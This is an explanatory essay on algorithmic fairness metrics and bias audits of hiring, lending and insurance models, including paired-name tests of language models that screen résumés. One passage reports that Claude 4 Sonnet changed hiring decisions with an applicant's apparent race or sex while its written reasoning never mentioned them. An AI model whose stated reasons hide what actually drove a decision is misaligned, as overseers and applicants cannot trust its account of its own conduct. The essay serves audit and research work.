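The predictor fails demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, even though the base rates are equal. It passes calibration because the marks are correct. Since nobody in either room has been wronged, Hedden concludes that failing the other metrics cannot in itself make a predictor unfair.

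His example also shows how gaps can cancel in Elzayn and Goldin's equation. People whose coins land heads have an average score of 0.69 in room A and 0.52 in room B. People whose coins land tails average 0.31 in room A and 0.48 in room B. The gaps are almost 17 points in opposite directions, and the budget is zero.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the mark on a coin describes that coin alone, whereas a hiring model judges an applicant by how other people with similar records turned out. They compare two models a car insurer could use: one sets a driver's premium from her own record, and the other from the records of people her age, for whose driving she is not responsible. They argue that the second practice needs a justification, which may depend on whether the model's errors harm different groups in proportion. A metric such as equalized odds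 might then be necessary. They claim only that an example about coins cannot rule this out.

Hedden's paper contains a partial answer. Hedden asks readers to imagine any well-calibrated model of human behaviour, such as one that predicts loan defaults, and to divide the people it scores between two rooms at random. Even if the model had learned from other people's records, a gap in a fairness metric between the rooms would not be unfair to anyone because of their room.

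The random assignment seems to be a more serious weakness. With thousands of people in each room, chance would almost never produce gaps this large. Real groups differ for reasons such as schooling, recruitment or data quality, some of which are unfair. Hedden accepts that a failed metric can be evidence of unfairness, so an employer can agree with his argument and still investigate every large gap.

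Hedden defends calibration on the ground that a score should mean the same thing for every group. But Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, points out that people do not consider a lack of calibration unfair bias when hiring is done without algorithms. Calibration is also too easy to satisfy, since giving everyone their group's base rate as a score is enough. Hedden himself says that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness.

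Hedden's argument also leaves open what people should do with a model's predictions. He compares a predictive model to a congestion charge, which costs poorer drivers a larger share of their income. Cutting their taxes may be a better remedy than exempting them from the charge. Similarly, an employer might keep its model and advertise jobs more widely to group B. Where no such remedy is feasible, Hedden accepts that there can be good reason to change or abandon even a fair model.

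### Error rates as grounds for suspicion

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) considers calibration ill-suited to measuring fairness. A calibrated score helps a manager decide what to believe about an applicant, but fairness usually concerns how the manager acts. She recommends comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. In her view, a difference in this ratio is not unfair in itself, but it gives reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the model compounds an earlier injustice.

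For COMPAS, the ratio is 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so errors tended to overstate the risk of black defendants and understate that of white defendants. In the hiring example, the ratio is 1 in group A (20% to 20%) and 0.43 in group B (8.6% to 20%), which suggests that the model's errors favor applicants in group A more than those in group B.

The hiring model makes equal numbers of false positives and false negatives within each group, with 100 of each in group A and 60 of each in group B. The ratios of the error rates differ only because group B has more unsuitable applicants, which lowers its false positive rate. In the COMPAS data, the imbalance remains in the counts, with 805 false positives and 532 false negatives for black defendants, and 349 false positives and 461 false negatives for white defendants. An employer who uses Hellman's ratio should probably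 calculate it with both rates and counts before concluding that something is wrong.

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel object more broadly that error rates are averages that include people whose cases were never close, a point Hedden also discusses. Suppose 700 more people from group B apply, all plainly unsuitable, and the model rejects them. Group B's false positive rate falls from 8.6% to 4.3%, although the model treats every other applicant as before. Corbett-Davies and Goel would compare borderline cases instead. The weakest applicants the model selects from each group should be equally promising, which a single threshold ensures if the scores are accurate.

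In a talk abstract posted as *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel adds that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect. Lending is a plausible example. If the hiring tables described loans, a lender could equalize false positive rates by lending to 80 more people in group B who would default. Goel does not recommend calibration instead, since he says it provides little guarantee of equitable decisions.

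Corbett-Davies and Goel are right that error rates depend on who applies, but the scores used in their own test depend on what the employer knows. If CVs from group B are less informative, more of its applicants will score close to the average, and suitable ones will miss the threshold more often. An employer can often learn more about applicants, for instance by setting a short work test, so a gap in true positive rates is worth investigating even if the same threshold applies to everyone.

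More accurate predictions would help on almost any of these views. Hellman suggests letting a model use race or sex to decide which other inputs to rely on. Housing instability, for example, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for black ones. Many developers assume that US law forbids this, but she argues that the law is less of a barrier than they think.

### When the target reflects past injustice

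Demographic parity does not depend on the target, so the case for it is strongest when the target is inaccurate. Suppose managers' ratings record 100 suitable people in group B as unsuitable, and the model rejects 90 of them. According to the ratings, the model selects 80% of suitable applicants in each group, but it actually selects 250 of the 400 suitable applicants in group B, or 62.5%. Equal opportunity, predictive parity and calibration would all miss this because they rely on the same ratings. The difference in selection rates, 50% versus 30%, would at least prompt someone to ask why.

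But requiring equal selection rates would overcorrect the error. Group B's true base rate would be 40%, so even a perfect model would have an impact ratio of 0.8. Without better data, the employer can't tell how much of the gap to close. It also can't tell which rejected applicants it has misjudged, so equal selection rates might not help them much.

The choice is harder when the ratings are accurate but group B has fewer suitable applicants because its members went to worse schools. Demographic parity then requires the employer to select some people who are less likely to do the job well. Its supporters can reply that someone has to bear the harm done by bad schools, and that applicants have already borne enough of it. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, because they treat bias as a departure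 from maximum profit. He would instead study how automated decisions affect people's welfare, both within and between groups. Under that approach, a difference in selection rates can matter even if every score is accurate.

The reply is persuasive when selection itself provides what people missed, as with a training scheme or a university place. It is weaker for a job that requires skills from the first day, because people hired without them may fail and lose the job. In that case, the employer would probably do more good by paying for training than by changing the threshold.

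### A procedure for choosing

These arguments narrow the choice of metric for a particular use, but they do not identify a single one. An employer can work through the choice in five steps.

1. Establish who bears each error. In hiring, a suitable person whom the model rejects loses a chance of a job, while an unsuitable person whom it selects loses an afternoon at an interview. This favours equal opportunity. In a fraud check, honest people bear the heaviest burden, which favours predictive equality.

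2. Decide whether to trust the target. A useful test is whether the employer could defend it to a rejected applicant. If not, the employer should find a better target and, until it has one, give more weight to selection rates.

3. Find out what the law fixes. Legal duties limit the choice whatever the moral arguments. An employer may have to report impact ratios even if it prefers another metric, and it may not be free to set a different threshold for each group.

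4. Set the tolerance before seeing the results. Bell and colleagues advise consulting subject experts and the people with a stake in the decision. If the plan contains several tolerances, the employer should check that they can all hold at its base rates. A tolerance set as a ratio needs care when rates are very low, because it would flag false positive rates of 0.01% and 0.1%, which hardly matter in most uses. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, puts a floor under the lower rate to avoid the problem. With a floor of 1%, those two rates have a ratio of 0.1 and raise no concern, while rates of 0.2% and 4% still have a ratio of 4.

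5. Record what the choice gives up. For each metric that the model fails, the risk plan should state the size of the gap, who bears it, why the employer accepts it and what would reopen the decision.

The employer in the example chose equal opportunity. Its risk plan would need these further entries:

| Metric given up | Result in groups A and B | Who bears the gap | Reason for accepting it | When to reconsider |
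|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rates of 50% and 30% | Group B: 200 fewer people selected than at group A's rate | The base rates differ, on a target that the employer trusts | If there is evidence that recruiters underrate group B |
| Predictive equality | False positive rates of 20% and 8.6% | Group B: 80 fewer unsuitable people get an interview than at group A's rate | Missing an interview costs an unsuitable applicant little | If selection starts to bring a larger benefit, such as a job offer without an interview |
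| Equal share of suitable people among those rejected | 20% and 8.6% | Group A: 57 more suitable people among its 500 rejections than at group B's rate | Closing the gap would give suitable people in group A a better chance than those in group B | If a more accurate model becomes available |

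## Carrying out a bias audit

After an employer chooses a metric and a tolerance, an auditor has to measure the model against them. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues point out in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) that laws calling for bias audits give little guidance on how to do this. Two auditors could examine the same hiring model and disagree because one counted interviews and the other counted job offers. The auditor should therefore write down the whole method before looking at any results, for the same reason the employer sets its tolerance in advance.

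### Deciding what to audit

An audit works best when it covers a single kind of decision, for one job at one employer, with one version of the model, over a stated period. Combining results from several jobs can hide a gap in one of them.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as selection, which is difficult when software ranks people without rejecting anyone. Lam and colleagues describe a hiring tool that shows candidates page by page, so recruiters are much more likely to contact those on the first page. For that tool, a place on the first page is probably a better definition of selection than a score above the median. Lam and colleagues also want companies to disclose every setting users can change and to justify the default value of each setting that affects the result.

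An audit can cover the model alone or the whole decision, including recruiters who overrule the model. New York City's hiring law does not specify which, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024). The choice can change the result. If recruiters rejected half of the group B applicants on the hiring model's shortlist and none from group A, the model's impact ratio would still be 0.6, but the employer's would be 0.3.

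Even a version number may not identify a model completely. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) ran the same models on the same data in different computing configurations. In one test, a language model with 24 billion parameters classified people in census records as employed or not. At reduced numerical precision, which companies use to save computing power, it selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and the gap in selection rates between the sexes fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the model passed only at reduced precision.

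Zhang and Chu don't consider such reversals routine. No verdict under the four-fifths rule changed, and every pass-or-fail verdict that did change was so close to the limit that sampling error alone could have changed the outcome. An auditor should record the exact configuration and treat results that close to the limit as inconclusive.

### Three kinds of audit

Auditors can analyse real outcomes, run paired tests, or inspect the data and the model.

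An outcome analysis compares what happened to the people in each group. The auditor needs records of the decisions and of people's groups, but no access to the model. This method reliably detects a large gap in selection rates, whatever the cause. If the employer also knows which applicants were suitable, the auditor can compare true positive rates. But outcomes alone don't explain a gap. Either narrow advertising or a biased target could have produced the hiring model's selection rates of 50% and 30%.

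In a paired test, the auditor submits two cases that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as the applicant's name. If the results differ consistently, the sign must be the cause. The auditor only needs to submit cases and see the results, and can do this before the employer uses the model on real applicants.

A paired test misses discrimination that works through anything the two applications share. For example, the earlier model that used only an applicant's home district would give both applications in every pair the same result. It would pass with a gap of zero while selecting 50% of group A and 30% of group B.

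An inspection can reveal causes, such as a group that is almost absent from the training data, a doubtful target, or an input like years of continuous service. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, whose news feed once weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as "likes". The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the weights earlier could have asked Facebook to justify them. But an inspection can't establish how large an effect is, because the same training data can produce models that behave quite differently.

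| Kind of audit | Access needed | What it reliably detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome analysis | Decisions and group membership; true outcomes for error rates | Large gaps in results between large groups | The cause of a gap |
| Paired test | Ability to submit cases and see results | An effect of the sign that differs within the pairs | Effects of schools, addresses and other details that the pairs share |
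| Inspection | Training data, design documents, sometimes the model itself | Missing groups, doubtful targets and inputs | The size of the effect on people |

An employer that can use only one audit method should usually examine outcomes, because they include the effects of every cause. If there is a gap, paired tests and inspection can help explain it.

### Access and independence

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, meaning the ability to submit any case to the finished model and see the result. They compare it to crash-testing a car without taking the engine apart. The company can keep its code and data secret, and the auditor can use the same test after the company rebuilds the model. Black-box access doesn't reveal the developers' reasons for their choices, and those reasons can matter in court.

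For an outcome analysis, good records are more important than black-box access. If an auditor submits 2,000 invented applications, the resulting selection rates depend on how closely the invented applicants resemble the real ones. A company may also run its system differently when it knows it is being tested, which is another reason to use independent auditors and give them records of live decisions.

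Independence can mean having no contract with the company. Lam and colleagues also accept auditors paid by the company, as in financial auditing, if there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. They prefer the company to do the calculations and the auditor to verify them, partly because auditors who run the tests themselves may not judge the results impartially. Several of them work for BABL AI, which carries out such audits. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that direct testing by the auditor may protect better against rubber-stamping. A reasonable compromise is to give the auditor the raw records and have it repeat the calculations.

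People who sue a company usually have much less access. In a US disparate-impact case, the claimant first has to show a gap, and the employer can respond that the practice serves a business need. The claimant must then prove that a less discriminatory alternative would have served that need equally well. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* that this seems to require claimants to train a rival model, although the company has the data, money and expertise.

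As a shortcut, Cen and colleagues propose training as few as seven small models and extrapolating how small a gap a large model could achieve without losing accuracy. The claimant would still need some of the company's training data, along with estimates of the model's size and the amount of data used to train it. They tested the method only on synthetic data, so it is too early to rely on it in court.

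### Finding out who belongs to which group

Self-report is usually the most accurate source of data on which groups people belong to. The employer asks applicants and keeps the answers away from recruiters and the model. But some people decline to answer, and they may have been more or less successful than those who do. The auditor should at least report how many answers are missing, since the gaps can leave a wide range of possible results.

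The alternative is to infer people's groups from other data. A common method in the United States combines surnames with addresses. It starts from the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, then adjusts this for the make-up of the neighbourhood. The result is a probability, such as a 70% chance that a person is Hispanic. The method tends to go wrong for people who took a spouse's surname, whose surname is common in several groups, or who live in an area where most people belong to another group.

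These errors can distort a gap in either direction. Suppose the auditor's method puts a quarter of each group in the hiring example into the wrong group. If the errors have nothing to do with who was selected, the measured selection rates are

0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 30% = 45% for those labelled A, and

0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 30% = 35% for those labelled B.

The gap shrinks from 20 points to 10. If the employer instead uses the model that considers only people's districts, and the auditor labels everyone in the north of the city A and everyone in the south B, the auditor also mislabels a quarter of each group. But the measured rates are now 60% and 20%, so the gap doubles to 40 points. The auditor therefore needs to know both the method's error rate and whether the errors are related to the decision. The auditor can check this by asking a random sample of applicants for their group and comparing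 the answers with the inferred labels.

The law may determine which demographic data an audit can use. New York's rules exclude inferred data, so applicants whose race or sex nobody recorded are left out of that part of the analysis. Lam and colleagues report that the city's regulators suggested an exception for test data, as opposed to records of real decisions. Except for mortgages, US lenders generally may not ask borrowers their race, so audits of other loans often rely on inferring it. In the EU, companies must meet the strict conditions in Article 4a of the AI Act.

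### How many people an audit needs

When two groups have different selection rates, the auditor has to consider whether chance could explain it. The usual method is the two-proportion z-test, which divides the gap by its standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance would produce such a result only 5% of the time if the true rates were equal.

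For the hiring model, z is 0.2/√(0.4 × 0.6 × 2/1,000) = 9.1. With the same rates but ten applicants per group, z would be 0.9. For samples below 30, Lam and colleagues require Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible ways of dividing the selections between the groups instead of using an approximation. With ten applicants per group, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as five selections to three about 65% of the time.

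The employer needs the test only to draw conclusions about people outside the data, such as whether future applicants will face a similar gap. Among these 2,000 applicants, the gap is 20 points, with no margin of error.

An auditor should calculate the necessary sample size before starting. This depends on power, the chance that the test will find a gap of a given size if it exists. For 80% power, the number of people per group is

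n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

To detect a difference between selection rates of 50% and 40%, an auditor needs about 385 people per group. Detecting a difference between 50% and 45% takes about 1,560 per group, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample needed. With only 30 people per group, measured rates of 50% and 25% would be barely significant (z = 2.0), and the auditor would miss a true gap that large about half the time.

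Testing for equal opportunity requires larger samples, because only suitable applicants count. Detecting a difference between true positive rates of 80% and 70% takes 291 suitable people per group. Since 30% of group B's applicants are suitable, the audit needs about 970 applicants from that group.

The required number also depends on how high the rates are. By the same formula, it takes about 280 people per group to tell apart error rates of 1% and 5%, but about 2,440 to tell apart 45% and 49%, although both gaps are 4 points. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) uses this relationship to define bias in terms of the sample size needed to reveal it.

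More complicated metrics can need more data still. One of them, ABROCA, averages the difference between two groups' true positive rates over all possible false positive rates. A group's AUC is the chance that a suitable person in it scores higher than an unsuitable one. In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025), a test of ABROCA with 500 people per group reached 80% power only when the groups' AUCs differed by at least 0.1. Power stayed low even with 2,000 people in total if one group or one outcome was much more common than the other.

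Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated that if a model rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members before even rejecting all of them would be significant. A model that treated everyone alike would still reject all 35 about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵), which is just rare enough to meet the threshold. If the model rejects half of all applicants, a group of ten can be enough, but only if it rejects at least nine of them. These limits mostly affect groups defined by a combination of characteristics, such as older women from a small ethnic minority, so audits may be least able to detect bias against the people most at risk of it.

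Paired tests need a different formula, because pairs in which both applications get the same result reveal nothing about the difference. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, the model selects only the application with a group A name 60 times and only the one with a group B name 40 times. Then

z = (60 − 40)/√(60 + 40) = 2.0,

which is just significant. If the model also selected both applications in 440 pairs, the selection rates would be 50% and 48%. An auditor who wrongly treated these as two unrelated samples would get a z of 0.9 and miss the effect.

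### Why significance and the four-fifths rule can disagree

The four-fifths rule measures the size of a gap and takes no account of chance. A significance test measures how well chance explains the gap, so in a very large sample even a trivial difference is significant. The two can therefore give opposite answers:

| Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio | 95% interval for the ratio | z |
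|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70, fails | 0.33 to 1.47 | 1.0, not significant |
| 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 0.60, fails | 0.54 to 0.67 | 9.1, significant |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90, passes | 0.87 to 0.93 | 7.1, significant |

Small samples can easily fail the four-fifths rule by chance. If an employer had 30 applicants from each group and decided whether to select each one by tossing a coin, it would fail the rule almost four times in ten.

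The interval is more useful than either verdict. In the first row, the true ratio could be far below 0.8 or well above 1, so the auditor needs more data. In the last row, the gap is almost certainly both real and smaller than the rule's limit. The employer then has to decide whether selecting 500 fewer people from group B is acceptable.

### Valid tests for prices

Many audits examine prices instead of yes-or-no decisions, and the usual tests can then give wrong results. Auditors often use regression, which fits a simple formula linking each price to the customer's group and to legitimate risk factors. Its standard errors treat whatever the formula can't explain as random noise. Huang and Hooker (2026) argue in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that most pricing algorithms contain no noise, since the same customer details always produce the same price. The unexplained part arises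 because the auditor's formula is simpler than the algorithm, and this part can be larger for one group than another. The only randomness comes from the auditor's choice of customer profiles. Huang and Hooker therefore use standard errors that account for the size of the unexplained part at each data point.

Huang and Hooker tested this on published quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers for one standard driver in 923 zip codes, 104 of which were at least half non-white. The corrected standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones, so auditors can't correct the usual ones with a fixed safety margin. After allowing for average claim costs and for whether the zip code was in Chicago, they found that all 34 insurers charged more in minority zip codes, by $34 to $158 a year. Every insurer failed a tolerance of 5% of the average price, or $18.51. The smallest gap, a price ratio of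 1.09, would have passed a limit based on the four-fifths rule.

The correction made a larger difference to a test for proxy discrimination, in which a factor such as neighbourhood risk partly stands in for race. Huang and Hooker fitted one formula without race and one with it, and measured how much the effect of neighbourhood risk changed. The usual test treats the two formulas as independent even though they use the same prices, which is the same mistake as ignoring the pairs in a paired test. This made the standard error about twelve times too large. The usual test found no significant change for any of the 34 insurers, while the corrected test found one for all of them. For 16 insurers, the change also exceeded 10%, the minimum Huang and Hooker had set for flagging an insurer.

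These figures are better evidence about the tests than about the insurers. They cover one kind of driver, compare neighbourhoods instead of individuals, and account for only two legitimate factors. The insurance industry has also disputed whether average claim costs reflect each company's own risks.

### Many groups and repeated audits

Each additional comparison brings another chance of a false alarm. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and the model treats every group alike, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

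The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each needs a z of about 3.02 instead of 1.96, and detecting a gap between rates of 50% and 40% takes 732 people per group instead of 385. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real gaps. The auditor starts with the strongest result and divides the 5% by 20, then by 19 for the next strongest, and so on until a result is not significant.

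A company could abuse either method by adding irrelevant comparisons until nothing was significant, so the auditor should fix the list in advance. Repeated audits create the same problem over time. Cen and Alur warn that the problem is worse if the number of audits isn't known beforehand or depends on earlier results. The correction is unnecessary if the company has to prove that every gap is within tolerance, because one lucky result isn't enough to pass the audit. In that case, extra comparisons make it harder for a fair model to pass.

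Auditors who can query the model may be able to examine many groups with fewer queries than random sampling requires. With random sampling, the number of queries grows in proportion to k/ε², where k is the number of groups and ε is the acceptable error in the estimated gap, so halving the error takes four times as many queries. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) describes a method in which the auditor submits sets of people, one from each group, and records how the model's results differ within each set. The auditor starts with a list of possible patterns of differences, discards those that the answers rule out, and queries only sets on which the remaining patterns disagree.

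Ajarra and Basu prove that the number of queries then grows no faster than roughly 1/ε, so halving the error ε takes about twice as many. In tests on three standard data sets, 1,000 of these queries generally gave smaller errors than random sampling. However, the proof assumes that the true pattern is in the auditor's initial set. An auditor who knows little about the model would have to start with a very large set, which could cancel much of the reduction in queries.

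### Reporting the result

Huang and Hooker recommend adding a verdict of insufficient information to pass and fail, for use when the margin of error crosses the limit. This verdict is needed because failing to find a significant gap does not show that there is none. New York's rules require enough data for a "statistically significant" audit, but Cen and Alur point out that no amount of data can produce a significant result if auditors presume the model is fair and it is.

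Lam and colleagues propose that auditors publish whether the company met each criterion, the overall outcome, and a statement of their independence. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but not change the conclusions. A useful report also gives the counts for every group, including those too small to test, so that readers can calculate other metrics. It should state how the auditor determined people's groups, how many people lack this information, and which comparisons the auditor made, including those that showed no disparity. If the auditor queried the system, Huang and Hooker also recommend recording the time and model version of each query.

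For the hiring model, the main finding might read: "In the last recruitment round, this version of the model selected 50% of the 1,000 applicants recorded as group A and 30% of the 1,000 recorded as group B. The gap is 20 points, with a 95% margin of error of 4.2 points." This finding establishes a sizeable difference between two large, recorded groups, on one measure and in one period. An audit of this size would probably have missed a gap of 3 points, and it can't show how the model treated disabled applicants if nobody recorded who they were.

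## Auditing language models that rank or assess people

The hiring model in the example scores every applicant by a fixed method, and the employer can check the results against a target. Both may be missing when an employer uses a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to respond to written instructions, called prompts. The employer can give it a job description and a CV and ask whether to interview the applicant. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model can answer without the ratings of earlier applicants that a conventional hiring model needs for training.

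Auditors of language models that rank or assess people often have no recorded outcome to test the model against, so they can't calculate true positive rates, predictive values or calibration. They can still compare selection rates, but these can be ambiguous. Gaebler and colleagues had the language model GPT-3.5 rate applicants for teaching jobs from 1 to 5. If a school selected only applicants rated 5, Black and Hispanic applicants were selected at higher rates than White applicants. If it also selected those rated 4, White applicants were selected at higher rates. The samples were too small for precise estimates, and neither result showed whether the model was biased or the applicants differed.

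An auditor has to test the prompt as well as the model. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four language models assess 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job. They asked for the assessments in six formats, including a yes-or-no decision, a score and a choice between two candidates. Scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than yes-or-no decisions did, while the choice between two candidates depended on which résumé came first. An employer that switches formats therefore needs a new audit, even if it keeps the same model.

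Free text adds another difficulty because auditors can measure it in many ways. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five mostly older models estimated a salary, listed suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model's salary estimates were higher for the male versions, by 1% to 3% on average. The recommendations used more words about warmth for women and more about agency for men. The job lists leaned only slightly towards managerial jobs for men, but in one model the top five jobs for the two versions overlapped only partly. An audit's verdict could therefore depend on which output, or which feature of it, the auditor measured.

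### The paired test, step by step

Most researchers avoid the lack of outcomes by using paired tests, which only require the model to treat matching applications alike.

The auditor begins with a set of résumés and removes anything that could reveal the applicant's group. Gaebler and colleagues used 801 real applications to a Texas school district, each with a résumé and a transcript of a video interview. They removed names, pronouns, colleges and any remark, such as a mention of a husband, that could contradict the identity they would add.

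Next, the auditor adds names that signal a group, using several for each group to keep one unusual name from skewing the result. Gaebler and colleagues took 20 pairs of first and last names for each combination of race and sex from North Carolina's voter records. They asked the models to identify each applicant's race and gender, because a model that does not recognize the group a name signals will show no gap. The answers usually matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. In a similar check by Keita and colleagues, four models almost always identified the Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab versions, but identified the White versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell.

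The auditor then submits every version with the same prompt. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. An employer auditing its own system should use the same prompt and settings it uses for real applicants.

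Even at zero temperature, a model can give different answers to the same request, so the auditor should repeat some requests to measure this noise. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentFairBench* that they mistakenly compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs of the same application. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for substantial bias. But the range of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so a model with no bias would have produced almost the same result. The spread across six groups should instead be compared with the range of six runs of the same application.

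Finally, the auditor counts the pairs in which the two applications got different answers. Gao and colleagues tested 24,024 pairs on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023. It selected only the applicant with a White name in 953 pairs and only the one with a Black name in 443. The gap in selection rates is therefore

(953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.1 percentage points,

and the formula for paired tests in the previous section gives z = 510/√1,396 = 13.6, far beyond what chance would explain. Gao and colleagues also allowed for the fact that each job advertisement supplied four pairs, which are not fully independent.

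Two controls make the result more informative. The first is a version with no name. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model rated an underqualified résumé lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name. Comparing only the men's and women's versions could miss this. The second is a gap of known size, added to test whether the method detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, altered some rankings to put one group half a position lower, and their method measured a gap of 0.48. It could not reliably distinguish added gaps of 0.1 or less from zero, so finding no gap with this method would not rule out gaps of that size.

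### What the main studies found

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested models that convert text into lists of numbers, which software can use to rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. They added names to 554 résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the closest 10% for each job. Across three models, résumés with White names were selected significantly more often in 85.1% of tests, and those with Black names in 8.6%. Résumés with men's names were selected more often in 51.9% of tests, and those with women's names in 11.1%. Résumés with White men's names were selected more often than those with Black men's names in every test.

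These percentages are shares of tests and don't measure the size of any gap. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, a summary of their research published by the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) wrote that Black men were selected "0% of the time" compared with White men. The figure means that no test favoured Black men, but readers could easily take it to mean that the models rejected them all.

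Gaebler and colleagues found gaps in the other direction. Most of their eight models gave women moderately higher ratings than men, and gave Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher ratings than White ones. The pattern remained when they tried several variations on GPT-3.5, such as rewording the prompt, telling the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, and replacing the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

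In another experiment, the measured bias depended heavily on how realistic the prompt was. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found almost no bias when they used simple hiring prompts with an instruction not to discriminate. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture from its public careers page. With details from Meta's page, three leading commercial models selected Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White applicants with otherwise identical résumés. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the settings, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points and consistently favoured Black and female applicants.

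Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. Reading a model's reasons therefore can't replace a paired test.

Gao and colleagues ran the largest comparison of models, covering 14 released between 2023 and 2026. Only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names. Nine models favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine gaps were no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

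Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether question format could explain the conflicting results, using five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, in hiring, lending and medical triage. An earlier study of charitable aid had reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal. None of their 36 comparisons between groups remained significant after correction, and in hiring, the gap between Black and White applicants in yes-or-no decisions was only 0.2 points. Their ranking tests in lending and triage were not sensitive enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one in the aid study.

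| Study | Task | Who did better | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Matching résumés to job descriptions | White and male names in most tests | Summary counts tests, not the size of gaps |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rating applicants for teaching jobs | Women and minority applicants | Moderate |
| Karvonen and Marks | Interview decisions with company details | Black and female applicants | Up to 12 points |
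| Gao and colleagues | Yes-or-no decisions on entry-level jobs | White and male names in one 2023 model; Black and female names, or neither, in newer ones | Up to 3.0 points by race and 5.8 by sex |
| Morla and colleagues | Hiring scores and decisions | White men scored lowest where there was an effect | Less than a third of the typical noise between runs |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Ratings, decisions and rankings | No group, after correction | 0.2 points in hiring decisions |
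| Roy and colleagues | Six forms of résumé assessment | No group, or very slight differences | Little or none |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimates | Men | 1% to 3% |

### Why the findings point in opposite directions

Gao and colleagues suggest that newer models differ because developers have changed the behavioural training that follows the initial training on text. That is plausible, but their evidence for a reversal rests on a single model from 2023. Gaebler and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-3.5 and found that it favoured women and minority applicants. The model's age can't be the whole explanation if GPT-3.5 favoured White applicants in one study and minority applicants in another.

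The task and the wording of the résumés also differ. Gao and colleagues asked for a decision on a phone interview, while Keita and colleagues asked what salary the applicant could expect. A model could favour women in the first task and still reproduce the real pay gap in the second. The salary study also described men and women differently, for example as "technical lead" for a man and "people manager" for a woman, and these descriptions accounted for some of the gap in its estimates. When Keita and colleagues made the descriptions identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior HR expert.

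The choice of names can reverse an audit's result. Wilson and Caliskan's main test used White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, to reflect the US population. When they used equally common names, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. Reporting only one of these tests can mislead, because the first is closer to what real applicants would experience, while the second helps separate a response to race from a response to unfamiliar names.

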